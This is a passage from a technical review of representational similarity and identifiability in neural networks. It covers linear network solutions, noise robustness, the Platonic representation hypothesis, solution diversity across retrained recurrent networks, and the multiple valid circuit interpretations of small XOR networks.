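Representational similarity analysis was reliable only for the low-norm classes. The correlation between two networks' similarity matrices stayed constant when both were low-norm solutions, but fluctuated unpredictably if either was a least-squares solution, even when both networks computed the same function. The correlation between a minimum weight-norm solution and a minimum representation-norm solution of the same task was still not perfect, so an imperfect score doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions.

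Linear prediction is another common way to compare two networks, or a network and a brain. Researchers fit a linear map from the hidden responses of the source to those of the target, and often take a good fit as evidence that both process information in the same way. In the random walks, the fit depended mainly on the class of solution and was only slightly better on average when the two networks computed the same function. Least-squares sources predicted other networks best, including networks that computed a different function. The fit was worst when the source was a low-norm network and the target was a least-squares one.

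The two-input example shows why. The responses (1, 3) and (0, 3) are linearly independent, so a linear map can turn them into any other pair of responses, including those of a network trained on the opposite targets. A linear map applied to (1, 0) and (0, 0) can only produce a zero response to the second input. A high score may therefore mean only that the source has kept information its own task doesn't need.

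Neuroscientists have found that neural responses to a stimulus can change over time while perception and behaviour remain stable, which they call representational drift. Similar drift in an artificial network can make a fixed decoder fail. When Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder at the start of a random walk through a network's weights, the decoder's error rose quickly, although the network's output remained correct.

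Minimizing the norms doesn't guarantee that a decoder will keep working. In the two-input example, the rotated minimum-norm solution has hidden responses (cos θ, sin θ) and (0, 0) and readout (cos θ, sin θ). Its output for the first input is always 1. A decoder fitted at θ = 0° uses only the first hidden unit and returns cos θ, which is 0 after a rotation of 90° and −1 after 180°. The similarity matrix stays the same. If a and c drift instead, the same decoder keeps working, but the similarity matrix changes. A stable similarity matrix is therefore not evidence that an old decoder still works, or vice versa.

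### Noise and generalization

Separately trained networks and brains often resemble each other more than this freedom would suggest, so Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that only solutions with a fixed similarity matrix have. Better generalization is not such an advantage. In the example, a new input (p, q) produces the output p for any a and c, so all these networks make the same errors on every possible test set. In general, the solutions that do best on a second dataset differ from other optimal solutions only in how their output depends on the unobserved part of the input, and their hidden responses to the training inputs can still vary.

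Robustness to noise in the input doesn't fix them either. If every input feature receives independent noise with variance σ², the expected loss is

(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖² + constant

This depends on the two layers only through their product. Least-squares solutions minimize it, and their similarity matrices can be almost anything.

Noise in the weights acts on each layer separately. Noise in the readout multiplies the hidden responses, so it does more damage when those are large. Noise in the first layer passes through the readout, so it does more damage when the readout weights are large. With the noise in each layer scaled to keep the formula simple, the expected loss over P training examples is

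(1/2P) (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant)

Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this, so maximal robustness to weight noise does determine the similarity matrix. The part that varies between solutions is the sum of squares in the table above, which is 20 for the first two networks and 2 for the third. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the readout and about 0.07 in the first layer, the root-mean-square output error is 0.32 in the first two networks and 0.10 in the third.

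This gives a possible reason for networks and brains to converge on similar representations, since synapses are noisy too. But the theorem applies only at the exact minimum, and the hidden representation can still vary in networks close to it. With a = 0.3 and c = 0.3 or −0.3, the sum of squares is 2.18, only 9% above the minimum, but the cosine similarity is 0.29 in one case and −0.29 in the other.

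### Nonlinear networks that read digits

No one has a complete description of the optimal solutions of general nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues tested examples. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, starting from small weights. The similarity matrix of its hidden responses reflected the digit classes. They then optimized the weights, keeping the predicted class of every image in the training set unchanged, until the hidden responses to 1,024 training images, displayed side by side, looked like a picture of two elephants.

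The constraint covers only the predicted classes, so the probabilities behind them and the predictions for new images may have changed. Braun and colleagues therefore also used changes that leave the output exactly the same. They rescaled hidden units, duplicated them while halving their outgoing weights, or added "nuisance" units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. They also tried altering only weights that have no effect on the output for the training images, such as those from pixels that are always black. These exact changes could also produce a similarity matrix unrelated to the task.

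The responses to noise largely matched the linear theory. Input noise harmed only the networks whose weights had been altered for unobserved input directions, because it activated those weights. Weight noise had the same effect on these networks as on the originals, but it raised the test error faster in networks with rescaled, duplicated or nuisance units. Duplication did the least harm of the three, since the noise in the copies partly averages out. Without noise, none of the changes raised the test error, so ordinary test accuracy would not have distinguished the altered networks from the originals.

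### Whether training finds low-norm solutions

These results show which solutions exist, but Braun and colleagues make no assumption about how a network reaches them. In the two-input example, gradient descent that starts at a = c = 3 stays there, because the error and its gradient are already zero.

The size of a linear network's initial weights can affect the hidden layer it ends up with. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that when gradient descent takes very small steps, the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant throughout training. This difference is zero in minimum weight-norm solutions. If all the weights start close to zero, the difference does too, so training that reaches an optimal solution ends near the minimum weight-norm class. If the initial weights are large, the difference can be large as well, and training doesn't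 remove it.

Weight decay directly favours small weights by shrinking every weight a little at each step, but the resulting similarity matrix depends on how the inputs are encoded. Suppose two linear networks with one hidden layer receive the same lengths, one in metres and the other in centimetres, so the second receives numbers 100 times as large. With a small amount of weight decay, the second network's hidden response to length is ten times as large as the first's, so length counts for more in its similarity matrix. Ziyin and Chuang show that such differences also occur in deeper linear networks.

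Stochastic gradient descent also favors some solutions over others, even without weight decay. Because its steps have a finite size and use random examples, it acts approximately as if the loss contained an extra penalty on the squared length of each example's gradient. In *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), Ziyin and Chuang study deep linear networks placed between fixed, invertible layers. They prove that if two such networks minimize the penalized loss, every hidden layer of one has the same similarity matrix as every hidden layer of the other, apart from an overall scale. The networks may have different widths and depths, and one may receive an invertibly transformed version of the other's inputs. Most solutions with the lowest ordinary loss don't have this property. They describe the result as independent of the initial weights.

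For a network with one hidden layer, the penalty has a close connection to weight noise. If the targets contain independent noise of equal strength in each of the K outputs, then at an optimal solution the penalty is proportional to

K‖W₁X‖² + ‖X‖²‖W₂‖²

Adding equally strong noise to all weights raises the expected loss in proportion to the same expression, apart from a constant. Under these conditions, stochastic gradient descent is therefore biased toward the solutions most robust to weight noise.

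The conditions are restrictive. If the targets contain no noise and the network fits them perfectly, the gradient is zero for every example, and so is the penalty. In the two-input example, the penalty would then not favour a = c = 0 over a = c = 3. Language models never fit their targets perfectly, because several tokens can usually follow a given text. But the remaining error depends on the text, because the next word is more predictable in some texts than in others. Ziyin and Chuang's proof requires the error to be independent of the input, and they note that perfect alignment fails otherwise.

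Developers also usually train language models with weight decay and variants of the Adam optimizer, but the proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent. Weight decay tends to equalize the sizes of successive layers, whereas the gradient penalty equalizes their gradients, and the two often conflict. Ziyin and Chuang leave open how far their result extends to other learning algorithms. They also note that a high learning rate can prevent training from converging to the aligned solution if the loss changes too steeply around it.

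One part of the argument carries over to transformers. An attention layer's query and key matrices determine which tokens it reads from, and they affect the loss only through their product. The same balance between gradients therefore applies to them wherever the gradient penalty is a good approximation. This restricts how their product is split between them, but it doesn't show that two language models have the same hidden states.

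The agreement in the linear model is also less informative than it sounds. The first and last layers do most of the computation. The intermediate layers are rotations, and they are all alike because they change their input so little.

### When identical predictions fix the last hidden layer

The task doesn't determine the hidden layer of the two-input network because one output can't reflect everything that two hidden units do. But a language model has many more possible output tokens than units in its last hidden layer, so if two models make exactly the same predictions, their last hidden states usually differ only by a linear map.

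For a text x, a language model computes a last hidden state f(x). It also has a learned vector g(y) for every token y, and it gives each token a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Comparing a token with a fixed reference token y₀ gives

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)]

Suppose the hidden state has M dimensions. Choose M tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. If a second model has hidden states f′ and the corresponding matrix L′, and both models give every token the same probability after every text, then

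Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x)

So one fixed linear map converts the second model's hidden states into the first model's. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) established this kind of result in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* for a large family of models, including some for images, text and audio.

The linear map is invertible if the hidden states and the token vectors each span all M dimensions. Researchers call this the diversity condition. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues consider it easy to satisfy for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand hidden dimensions. The network in the two-input example fails the condition because its single readout vector spans only one of the two hidden dimensions.

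If an invertible linear map relates two models' hidden layers, a linear probe can decode the same information from both, although the researcher has to refit the probe for each model. A linear function can also predict each layer perfectly from the other. Representational similarity analysis can still give different results for the two models, because the map can stretch some directions more than others and so change the similarity matrix.

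### When predictions are only close

Separately trained models almost never make exactly the same predictions. Researchers usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Ordinary training minimizes a model's KL divergence from the data. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their last hidden states are far from linearly related.

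Their construction starts with a model whose hidden states form one cluster for each label, close to that label's vector. A second model rearranges the clusters and moves the label vectors with them. Both models still give the correct label the highest probability, but clusters that are close together in one model may be far apart in the other. The predictions differ mainly in the small probabilities of wrong labels, which have little weight in the KL divergence. When the researchers increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related hidden states, never rose above 0.001.

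Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional last hidden layer on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one network, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55, so similar performance doesn't guarantee similar hidden states. Their predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the example doesn't test what happens when predictions nearly agree. The hidden layer also had very few dimensions for ten classes, and language models have far more.

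*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a different measure of closeness does guarantee that two models' last hidden states are close to linearly related, provided the distance is small enough. The measure is the average squared difference between the two models' logits, after centring each model's logits around zero. A logit is a token's score, f(x)·g(y), before the model converts it into a probability. Unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones in this average.

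The KL divergence can provide a similar guarantee if both models give every token a probability of at least τ. In that case,

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't be larger than 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the divergence is at least 23 million. The models would have to agree almost perfectly for this bound to constrain their hidden states at all.

This matters for distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher. The usual method minimizes the KL divergence between their predictions. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved these concepts better. An interpretation of the teacher may therefore not apply to a student, even if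 the student gives the same answers.

### Intermediate layers

Interpretability researchers often study earlier layers, whose effect on the output is nonlinear. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (March 2026) prove a theorem that extends to these layers. If two networks have the same outputs and their later layers roughly preserve distances, then their intermediate hidden states are nearly the same up to a rigid transformation (a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts). Rigid transformations leave distances unchanged, so this result is stronger than agreement up to a linear map.

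Let g and g′ be the functions that the later layers of the two networks compute. Since the outputs are equal, one can convert an intermediate state of the first network into a state of the second by applying g and then reversing g′. If g and g′ both nearly preserve distances, so does this conversion. Known theorems in geometry then show that the conversion must be close to a rigid transformation. More exactly, suppose the later layers stretch or shrink short distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. The largest remaining difference between the two sets of hidden states is then at most

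c √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the set of hidden states and c depends only on their dimension.

The proof also requires that g be smooth and give different outputs for different hidden states, and that the possible hidden states form a convex set, without gaps or holes. These conditions exclude the two-input network because its readout ignores the second hidden unit, so hidden states that differ only in that unit produce the same output.

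Trained language models are unlikely to meet all of these conditions. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so the hidden states they produce are separate points and can't form a convex set. An intermediate state may also contain information that the model needs for later tokens but not for the next one. If the later layers nearly erase this information from the prediction, they don't preserve distances. Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

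Applying the result to GPT-type models raises another difficulty. Nelson and colleagues start from the last hidden layer, and identical predictions determine that layer only up to a linear map. This map can stretch distances, so the intermediate layers agree up to a rigid transformation only if the map is close to rigid.

The bound is also loose. For hidden states with three dimensions, c is about 18.8. The bound then guarantees an error smaller than the diameter of the whole set of hidden states only if L is less than about 0.0014, which means the later layers can change short distances by no more than 0.14%. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test how well a real network preserves distances, but they argue that common regularization techniques push networks toward preserving them.

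Their experiments support the direction of the effect, though not the size of the bound. They trained pairs of autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on MNIST. The activation function multiplied negative values by a slope α between 0 and 1, so the three-layer reconstruction part could change distances by a factor of at most 1/α³. With α = 0.5 this limit is eight, far too large for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. Even so, the hidden states of the two networks in a pair matched more closely when the reconstruction part distorted distances less.

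Nelson and colleagues tested the older prediction of agreement up to a linear map on two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The best linear map left an average error of 13.1% of the diameter, compared with 15.0% for the best rigid map with rescaling and 21.9% for the best reordering of units. Much of the difference that remains after the best reordering is therefore a rotation that mixes units. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, can find matching directions without first comparing the copies. In Pythia, it closed only a quarter of the gap between reordering and the best rigid map.

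## Training the same task again: recurrent networks and large models compared across runs

The theorems describe which hidden layers a network could have. Researchers study which ones training produces by training many networks on the same task and comparing their hidden layers. Small recurrent networks often learn several distinct mechanisms across runs, although on some tasks nearly every run finds the same one. Separately trained large models partly match in which inputs they represent as similar, but researchers dispute how closely they match.

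A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and computes each hidden state from the current input and the previous hidden state:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + Wₓ xₜ + b)

The hidden state can therefore carry a memory, and a mechanism here is a way of moving through the space of hidden states.

### One timing task, four common solutions

*Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks* (Jarne and Laje, 2019) reported that networks trained on simple memory and logic tasks reached the same performance with different underlying dynamics. *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) mapped the different solutions more systematically.

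The simplest network in the study has two neurons and four weights. It starts at the point (1, 0) and is trained to be at (0, 1) at time 10. Across 10,000 training runs, some networks come to rest near the target, others keep moving around a loop that passes close to it, and others pass through it and then decay to zero. The training error measures only the state at time 10, so it doesn't reflect these differences.

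In a more realistic task, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and then a "Set" pulse 20 to 50 steps later. It must then wait for the same interval before producing a "Go" pulse. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks on this task, each with 20 to 50 hidden units. In one network, the internal state moves along an almost circular path after Ready, and Set sends it to a different region to time the second interval. Another network uses a single path for both intervals. After Ready, it counts down from the longest interval it was trained on, and Set moves its state back to an earlier point on the same path.

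Both networks perform well on intervals of 20 to 50 steps. But if Set comes too late, the second network finishes its countdown and produces Go before Set arrives. The first network cycles through the same states while it waits.

To classify all 400 networks, the researchers reduced each one to a small graph. The nodes are groups of hidden states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures, and the arrows show how the network moves between groups, either without input or after an input pulse. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the networks. A classifier given only hidden activity from the training range predicted a network's type better than chance, but it confused the two most common types, which differ only in what happens after Go.

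The mix of solutions depends on both the architecture and the task. The most common solution among networks with gated units, which learn when to overwrite their memory, never occurred in the 400 ordinary networks. When networks had to add up one of two input streams, chosen by a cue, their responses to unusual inputs differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues suspect that a task leaves less room for different solutions when the output must be informative at every moment, as it must here, than when it matters only at the end of a trial.

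### Measuring the diversity of 3,400 networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked what makes solutions more or less diverse. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: remembering bits, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. Each condition had 50 networks with different random weights, and training stopped at the same error threshold for all networks on a task. They measured diversity at three levels:

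- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- For hidden dynamics, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). It fits each network with a linear rule A that predicts the next hidden activity from recent activity, and compares two rules after the best rotation or reflection C: min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖.
- For weights, they compared the recurrent weight matrices after the best reordering P of the hidden units: min ‖W₁ − Pᵀ W₂ P‖.

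The table shows how four changes affected the diversity between runs.

| Change | Hidden dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Less diverse | More diverse | Less diverse |
| Stronger feature learning | Less diverse | More diverse | More diverse |
| More hidden units | Less diverse | Less diverse | Less diverse |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Less diverse | Less diverse | Less diverse |

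Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's hidden features instead of relying on the initial random ones. Complex tasks require more feature learning, so the weights move further from their random starting points and differ more between runs, while the dynamics become more alike. The effect of network size holds when feature learning is kept equally strong. Widening a network in the usual way tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics more diverse.

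The differences in dynamics are larger than measurement noise. When Huang and colleagues split the recorded activity of a single network in two and compared the halves, the DSA distance was on average about a tenth of the distance between networks. The measures of behaviour and weights are cruder. Two networks count as identical in behaviour if their errors on long trials are equally large, even if they fail in different ways. The weight distance allows for reordering of units but not for the sign flips that leave a tanh network's function unchanged, so some of the measured diversity in weights may not reflect any difference in function.

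The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the strongest directions of activity in two networks and measures how well linear combinations of them correlate. It treats time steps as unrelated samples. Diversity measured with SVCCA did not consistently follow the pattern in the table.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

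If every run finds the same solution, the task may allow no other, or training may never reach the others. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated these possibilities on the task with two input streams and a cue. They trained 40 ordinary networks, with ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales, and all found the same solution. In this solution, the hidden state moves along a line of near-resting points for each cue, and its position on the line records the running total.

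They then trained a new network with a penalty for resembling the old one. The penalty measures how well a linear map M can predict the old network's activity Y from the new network's activity X:

r² = 1 − min ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

The similarity penalty excludes the part of the activity that the output layer reads, because two networks with the same output must match there. A third network can be penalized for resembling the first two, and each later network for resembling all those before it.

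The direction of prediction matters because a network could keep an exact copy of the old solution in a few dimensions and fill the rest with large, irrelevant activity. Similarity scores based on all the activity could then fall almost to zero, so a low score is weak evidence that two retrained networks use different mechanisms. The old network would also predict the new one badly, but the new network would still predict the old one perfectly, so this penalty detects the copy.

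The penalized networks solved the task with oscillations. The shape of the path showed which cue was active, and the running total no longer corresponded to a position on a line of resting points. A linear readout still recovered the relevant input fairly consistently but often gave wrong values for the irrelevant one. The alternative networks trained to remember three bits did so without stable resting states. Some alternative solutions performed better than the standard ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

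A later study explains why ordinary training favours persistent activity. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analysed a linear network that must reproduce a number z after a delay τ. With input weights b, recurrent weights W and a readout c of length 1, the only requirement is

cᵀ exp((W − I)τ) b = 1

Gradient descent from small weights finds a solution in which a single active direction, aligned with the readout, holds the number throughout the delay. This solution is close to the one with the smallest weights, but its activity is high. For z = 1, the squared activity summed over the delay is at least τ. A chain of N units can instead pass the number along, amplifying it so that it reaches the readout at the end of the delay. With strong amplification, this sum falls to about πτ/N, or 3% of τ for 100 units.

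The chain requires large weights and is more sensitive to noise. It is also harder to interpret, because its most active directions are not the ones that most influence the output. A researcher who kept only the most active directions, as is common, could discard the activity that most affects the output.

### Networks that switch rhythms

Several mechanisms can also coexist in one network. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between theta (4–7 Hz), alpha, beta and gamma (30–50 Hz) rhythms whenever they received a pulse. The loss depended only on the frequencies in the average activity of all units, so it did not directly constrain individual units.

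The networks switched rhythm in three ways. Sometimes a different group of units became active. Sometimes the same units stayed active but their average level shifted, which changed their oscillation frequency. In other cases the units changed their timing relative to one another, so that only some frequencies cancelled in the average.

In every run, the units behind the theta rhythm formed a separate population, and a small number of fast-reacting units dominated the high frequencies. The runs differed in which other rhythms shared units and which mechanism was behind a given switch. A researcher who studied only one of the 20 networks could not have known which of these findings were general.

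In biology, degeneracy is the ability of different structures to perform the same function. For example, Marder's model neurons fired in the same way despite having quite different electrical currents.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim in the other direction is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed for large models in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the models differ in architecture, training data and type of input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to.

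Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model's hidden states and counted how many the two models shared. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

Later studies tested the claim with other measures, each of which ignores something by design.

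| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which k inputs are closest to each input | Distances, and how the remaining inputs are arranged |
| Spanning-tree overlap | Which pairs are linked in the shortest tree that connects all inputs | Lengths of the links, and all other pairs |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | All similarities between pairs of inputs | Rotations, reflections and overall scale |
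| SVCCA | The strongest directions of activity | Stretching and mixing of those directions |

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA gives unrelated models a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions. For example, if two models' activity spreads evenly over 300 dimensions, 1,024 randomly paired inputs produce a score of about 0.29. Comparing each input's ten nearest neighbours instead gives a chance score of about 0.01 in any number of dimensions. Studies also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

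To correct for both effects, they shuffled the image-caption pairs many times, recalculated the best match each time, and used a high value among these chance scores as the new zero. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

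*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against convergence in detail. With only 1,024 inputs, an image's nearest neighbour may have little in common with it, and two models can agree because the collection contains no closer match. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million inputs, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between models with the same type of input remained stable. The benefit of stronger language models also levelled off among recent models. The researchers conclude that images and text share broad categories but not the arrangement within them. They acknowledge work from 2025 and 2026 that translates between the representations of separately trained models, sometimes without paired examples, but object that those tests used restricted settings.

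*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) extended the evidence for convergence beyond neighbours by showing that spanning-tree overlap also rose with model capability after calibration. The paper then required the lengths of shared links to match, multiplying each link by exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂|/t), where d₁ and d₂ are its normalized lengths in the two models. Lowering t makes this requirement stricter. A link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps 91% of its weight at t = 1, but almost none at t = 0.01. As t fell, agreement weakened and the trend with model capability flattened.

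### How far the disagreement comes from the measures

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the measures with each other in *From Plato to Aristotle*, and their comparison resolves much of this conflict. With k fixed at ten, the ten neighbours are closer to each input in a larger collection, so the test becomes finer. If k grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays nearly constant. The fall that Koepke and colleagues reported is thus at least partly due to a change of scale, which is compatible with their view that the agreement is coarse.

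Spanning trees are less global than they appear, because they always link each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of the links shared between vision and language models. The other shared links were usually more numerous than chance would predict, but they showed no established trend with model size.

The evidence against global convergence is also weaker than it first seemed. Layers with many effective dimensions raise the chance score for the best match, so calibration can remove a real trend. In three LLaMA models, calibration changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at the middle or last layer instead, the trend kept its sign in all four model families. But in one family, leaving out a step that clips extreme values reversed the trends of both CKA and nearest neighbours. Whether models converge in their overall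 geometry is therefore an open question.

Shi and colleagues also compared copies of one language model, Pythia-410M, trained from different random seeds. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned images, the median trend in the copies' neighbour overlap was a drop of about 4%, compared with 91% for vision-language pairs. Models trained the same way can thus agree in much finer detail than models that share only their subject matter.

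None of these measures shows how a model uses its representation. In models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that agreement between models was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. Two models may therefore group inputs the same way and still compute their answers differently.

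### Requirements of the task and biases of training

Agreement between runs can have causes other than the task, such as shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that the agreement left after training comes from shared architecture and data. The comparison shows that a high score can arise without any learning, but it doesn't prove the paper's conclusion, since training could replace one kind of agreement with another.

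The training method also affects whether networks form similar representations. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders on the same task with separate samples. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs met the threshold for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however many examples they had. With weight decay, pairs reliably agreed on all three from 4,096 examples upwards. The task was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Larger networks trained on images followed this pattern only partly. With 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay. Noise in the weights would also push networks towards shared representations, as the proofs about linear networks showed.

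Disagreement between runs doesn't show that any one network is multistable. Huang and colleagues start every network with all hidden units at zero, so only restarting a network from other states could reveal multistability.

A network that remembers three bits typically has eight stable states when it receives no input. Unlike the states of the trained oscillator network, each gives a different output.

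### A mechanism found in one trained network

Finding a mechanism in one trained network shows that the task can be solved that way, but gives little evidence of how often training produces that mechanism. If four mechanisms were equally common, two researchers who each analysed one network would find different mechanisms three times out of four.

Training more networks rules out alternatives slowly. An alternative that arises in 7% of runs would be missing from a sample of 40 networks about one time in 20 (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.055). Even when every run agrees, the result describes only the training procedure used, as Qian and Pehlevan's 40 matching networks demonstrate. To claim that a task requires a mechanism, a researcher also has to search for alternatives, for instance by penalizing similarity, or prove that none exist. Refitting a sparse autoencoder with different seeds doesn't help with this,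 because it only repeats the analysis on the same network.

Researchers can separate solutions that agree on the training data with less effort by testing them on new inputs for which the candidate mechanisms would produce different outputs. In the timing task, a researcher who suspects a shared countdown can delay Set beyond 50 steps and see whether Go comes first. Sending another Set pulse after Go shows whether the network can respond again. In the two-pulse comparison task, some networks store the first pulse in an oscillation and others in a nearly constant state. Longer delays and stronger pulses made the oscillation visible in the output.

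Such tests can prove that two networks differ but not that they work alike, as the linear examples showed. Networks with similar dynamics on the training data may also behave differently on other data. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, stronger feature learning made the networks' hidden dynamics more alike but their errors on longer trials more varied, possibly because the networks had fitted the training trials too closely.

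## Analysing one fixed network again: circuits and sparse autoencoders

Analyses of retrained networks can disagree because training produced different mechanisms, but two analyses of the same fixed network examine identical weights and activations. If their explanations still differ, the method may be unstable, in which case more data or computing power would make the results agree. Alternatively, several explanations may satisfy the method's criteria equally well, and then a more precise analysis doesn't help.

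### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unstable methods by studying networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. An explanation consists of a set of logic gates, such as "and" and "or", and a mapping from each gate to the units that carry it out and from those units' activations to 0 or 1.

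One strategy looks for the location first. The researchers delete units and connections, run what remains as a network of its own, and calculate

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree)

A circuit is perfect if its error is zero. An interpretation of a perfect circuit assigns a logic gate to each unit. The assignment is consistent if each unit's gate, applied to the 0s and 1s represented by the units below, always gives the 0 or 1 represented by the unit's own activation.

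The other strategy starts with an algorithm, for instance "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and looks for units that hold its intermediate values. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tests a proposed match with activation patching:

1. Run the network on a source input and record the units that supposedly hold one intermediate value, such as "A or B".
2. Run the network on a base input, but with the recorded activations in those units.
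3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

IIA is the share of base and source input pairs for which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's after the intervention. For example, the base (0, 0) and the source (1, 1) both normally give the output 0. The algorithm takes "A or B" = 1 from the source and keeps "A and B" = 0 from the base, so it outputs 1, and the network should do the same.

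Neither strategy led to a single explanation. The network contains 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. For two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 minimal mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm. Counting only minimal mappings excludes variants that another perfect mapping already covers.

### Where the many interpretations come from

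A second XOR network of the same size has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of these circuits, and the list shows why there are so many.

In some of these interpretations, the first unit of the second hidden layer (P) is 1 when the two inputs are equal, and the second unit (Q) is 1 when they differ. P and Q therefore always have opposite values. Four different gates for the output unit fit the data, because their outputs differ only when P and Q are equal, which never happens.

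| Gate for the output unit | P = 0, Q = 1 (occurs) | P = 1, Q = 0 (occurs) | P = 1, Q = 1 (never) | P = 0, Q = 0 (never) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P implies Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q and not P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher could rule out three of the gates by forcing P and Q into the two missing combinations. But the network never enters these states by itself, so the result would show how it responds to an artificial state. Patching a single unit in the hand-solved oscillator network had the same problem.

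The choice of cut-off between 0 and 1 adds further interpretations. Each first-layer unit in this circuit has separate activation levels for inputs with no, one and two true values, so the same unit computes "not both" with a low cut-off and "neither" with a high one. This part of the ambiguity comes from requiring binary gates. If three values were allowed, the unit could be described as counting the true inputs.

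Some of the competing algorithms are also more alike than they look. Of 56 ways to write XOR as a formula, four had perfect mappings in this network. One is "not (A and B), and (A or B)", and another is "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". These are the same statement rewritten by a standard rule of logic, and they use the same hidden units. The remaining two add a redundant step. The location of "A or B" is still ambiguous, however, because either of two first-layer units can hold it.

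### When two explanations count as the same

Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one phenomenon if they serve different purposes or differ in their level of detail. Méloux and colleagues anticipate this objection, so they compare only explanations with the same purpose and type of simplification. They call two such explanations incompatible if they name different algorithms or different locations. This definition can still count two wordings of one idea as a conflict, as the rewritten formulas show.

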